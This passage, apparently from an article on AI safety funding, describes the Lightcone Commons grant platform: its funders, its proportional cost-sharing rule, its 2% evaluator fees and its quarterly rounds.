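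### A second platform

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, uses the S-Process for a wider group of donors. Its first money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Mowshowitz, an evaluator for the first round, said the organisers expected to distribute about $20 million in that round.

Anyone giving at least $100,000 in a year can take part as a funder, and can follow the evaluators' advice, ignore it or bring in their own evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $30 million, the first pays $50,000 of a $200,000 grant and the second pays $150,000. This reduces the temptation to hold back in the hope that the other will pay.

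Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders let them direct, so an evaluator directing $5 million would earn $100,000. This pays for careful work but also rewards evaluators whose opinions appeal to funders. An evaluator who believed in an unpopular subject such as agent foundations might earn less for saying so, unless at least one funder agreed.

Lightcone Commons may appeal to independent researchers mainly because of its speed. It plans four rounds a year, so a mathematician whose grant was not renewed could try again within about three months instead of waiting for SFF's next yearly round. Evaluators can also recommend people who have not applied.
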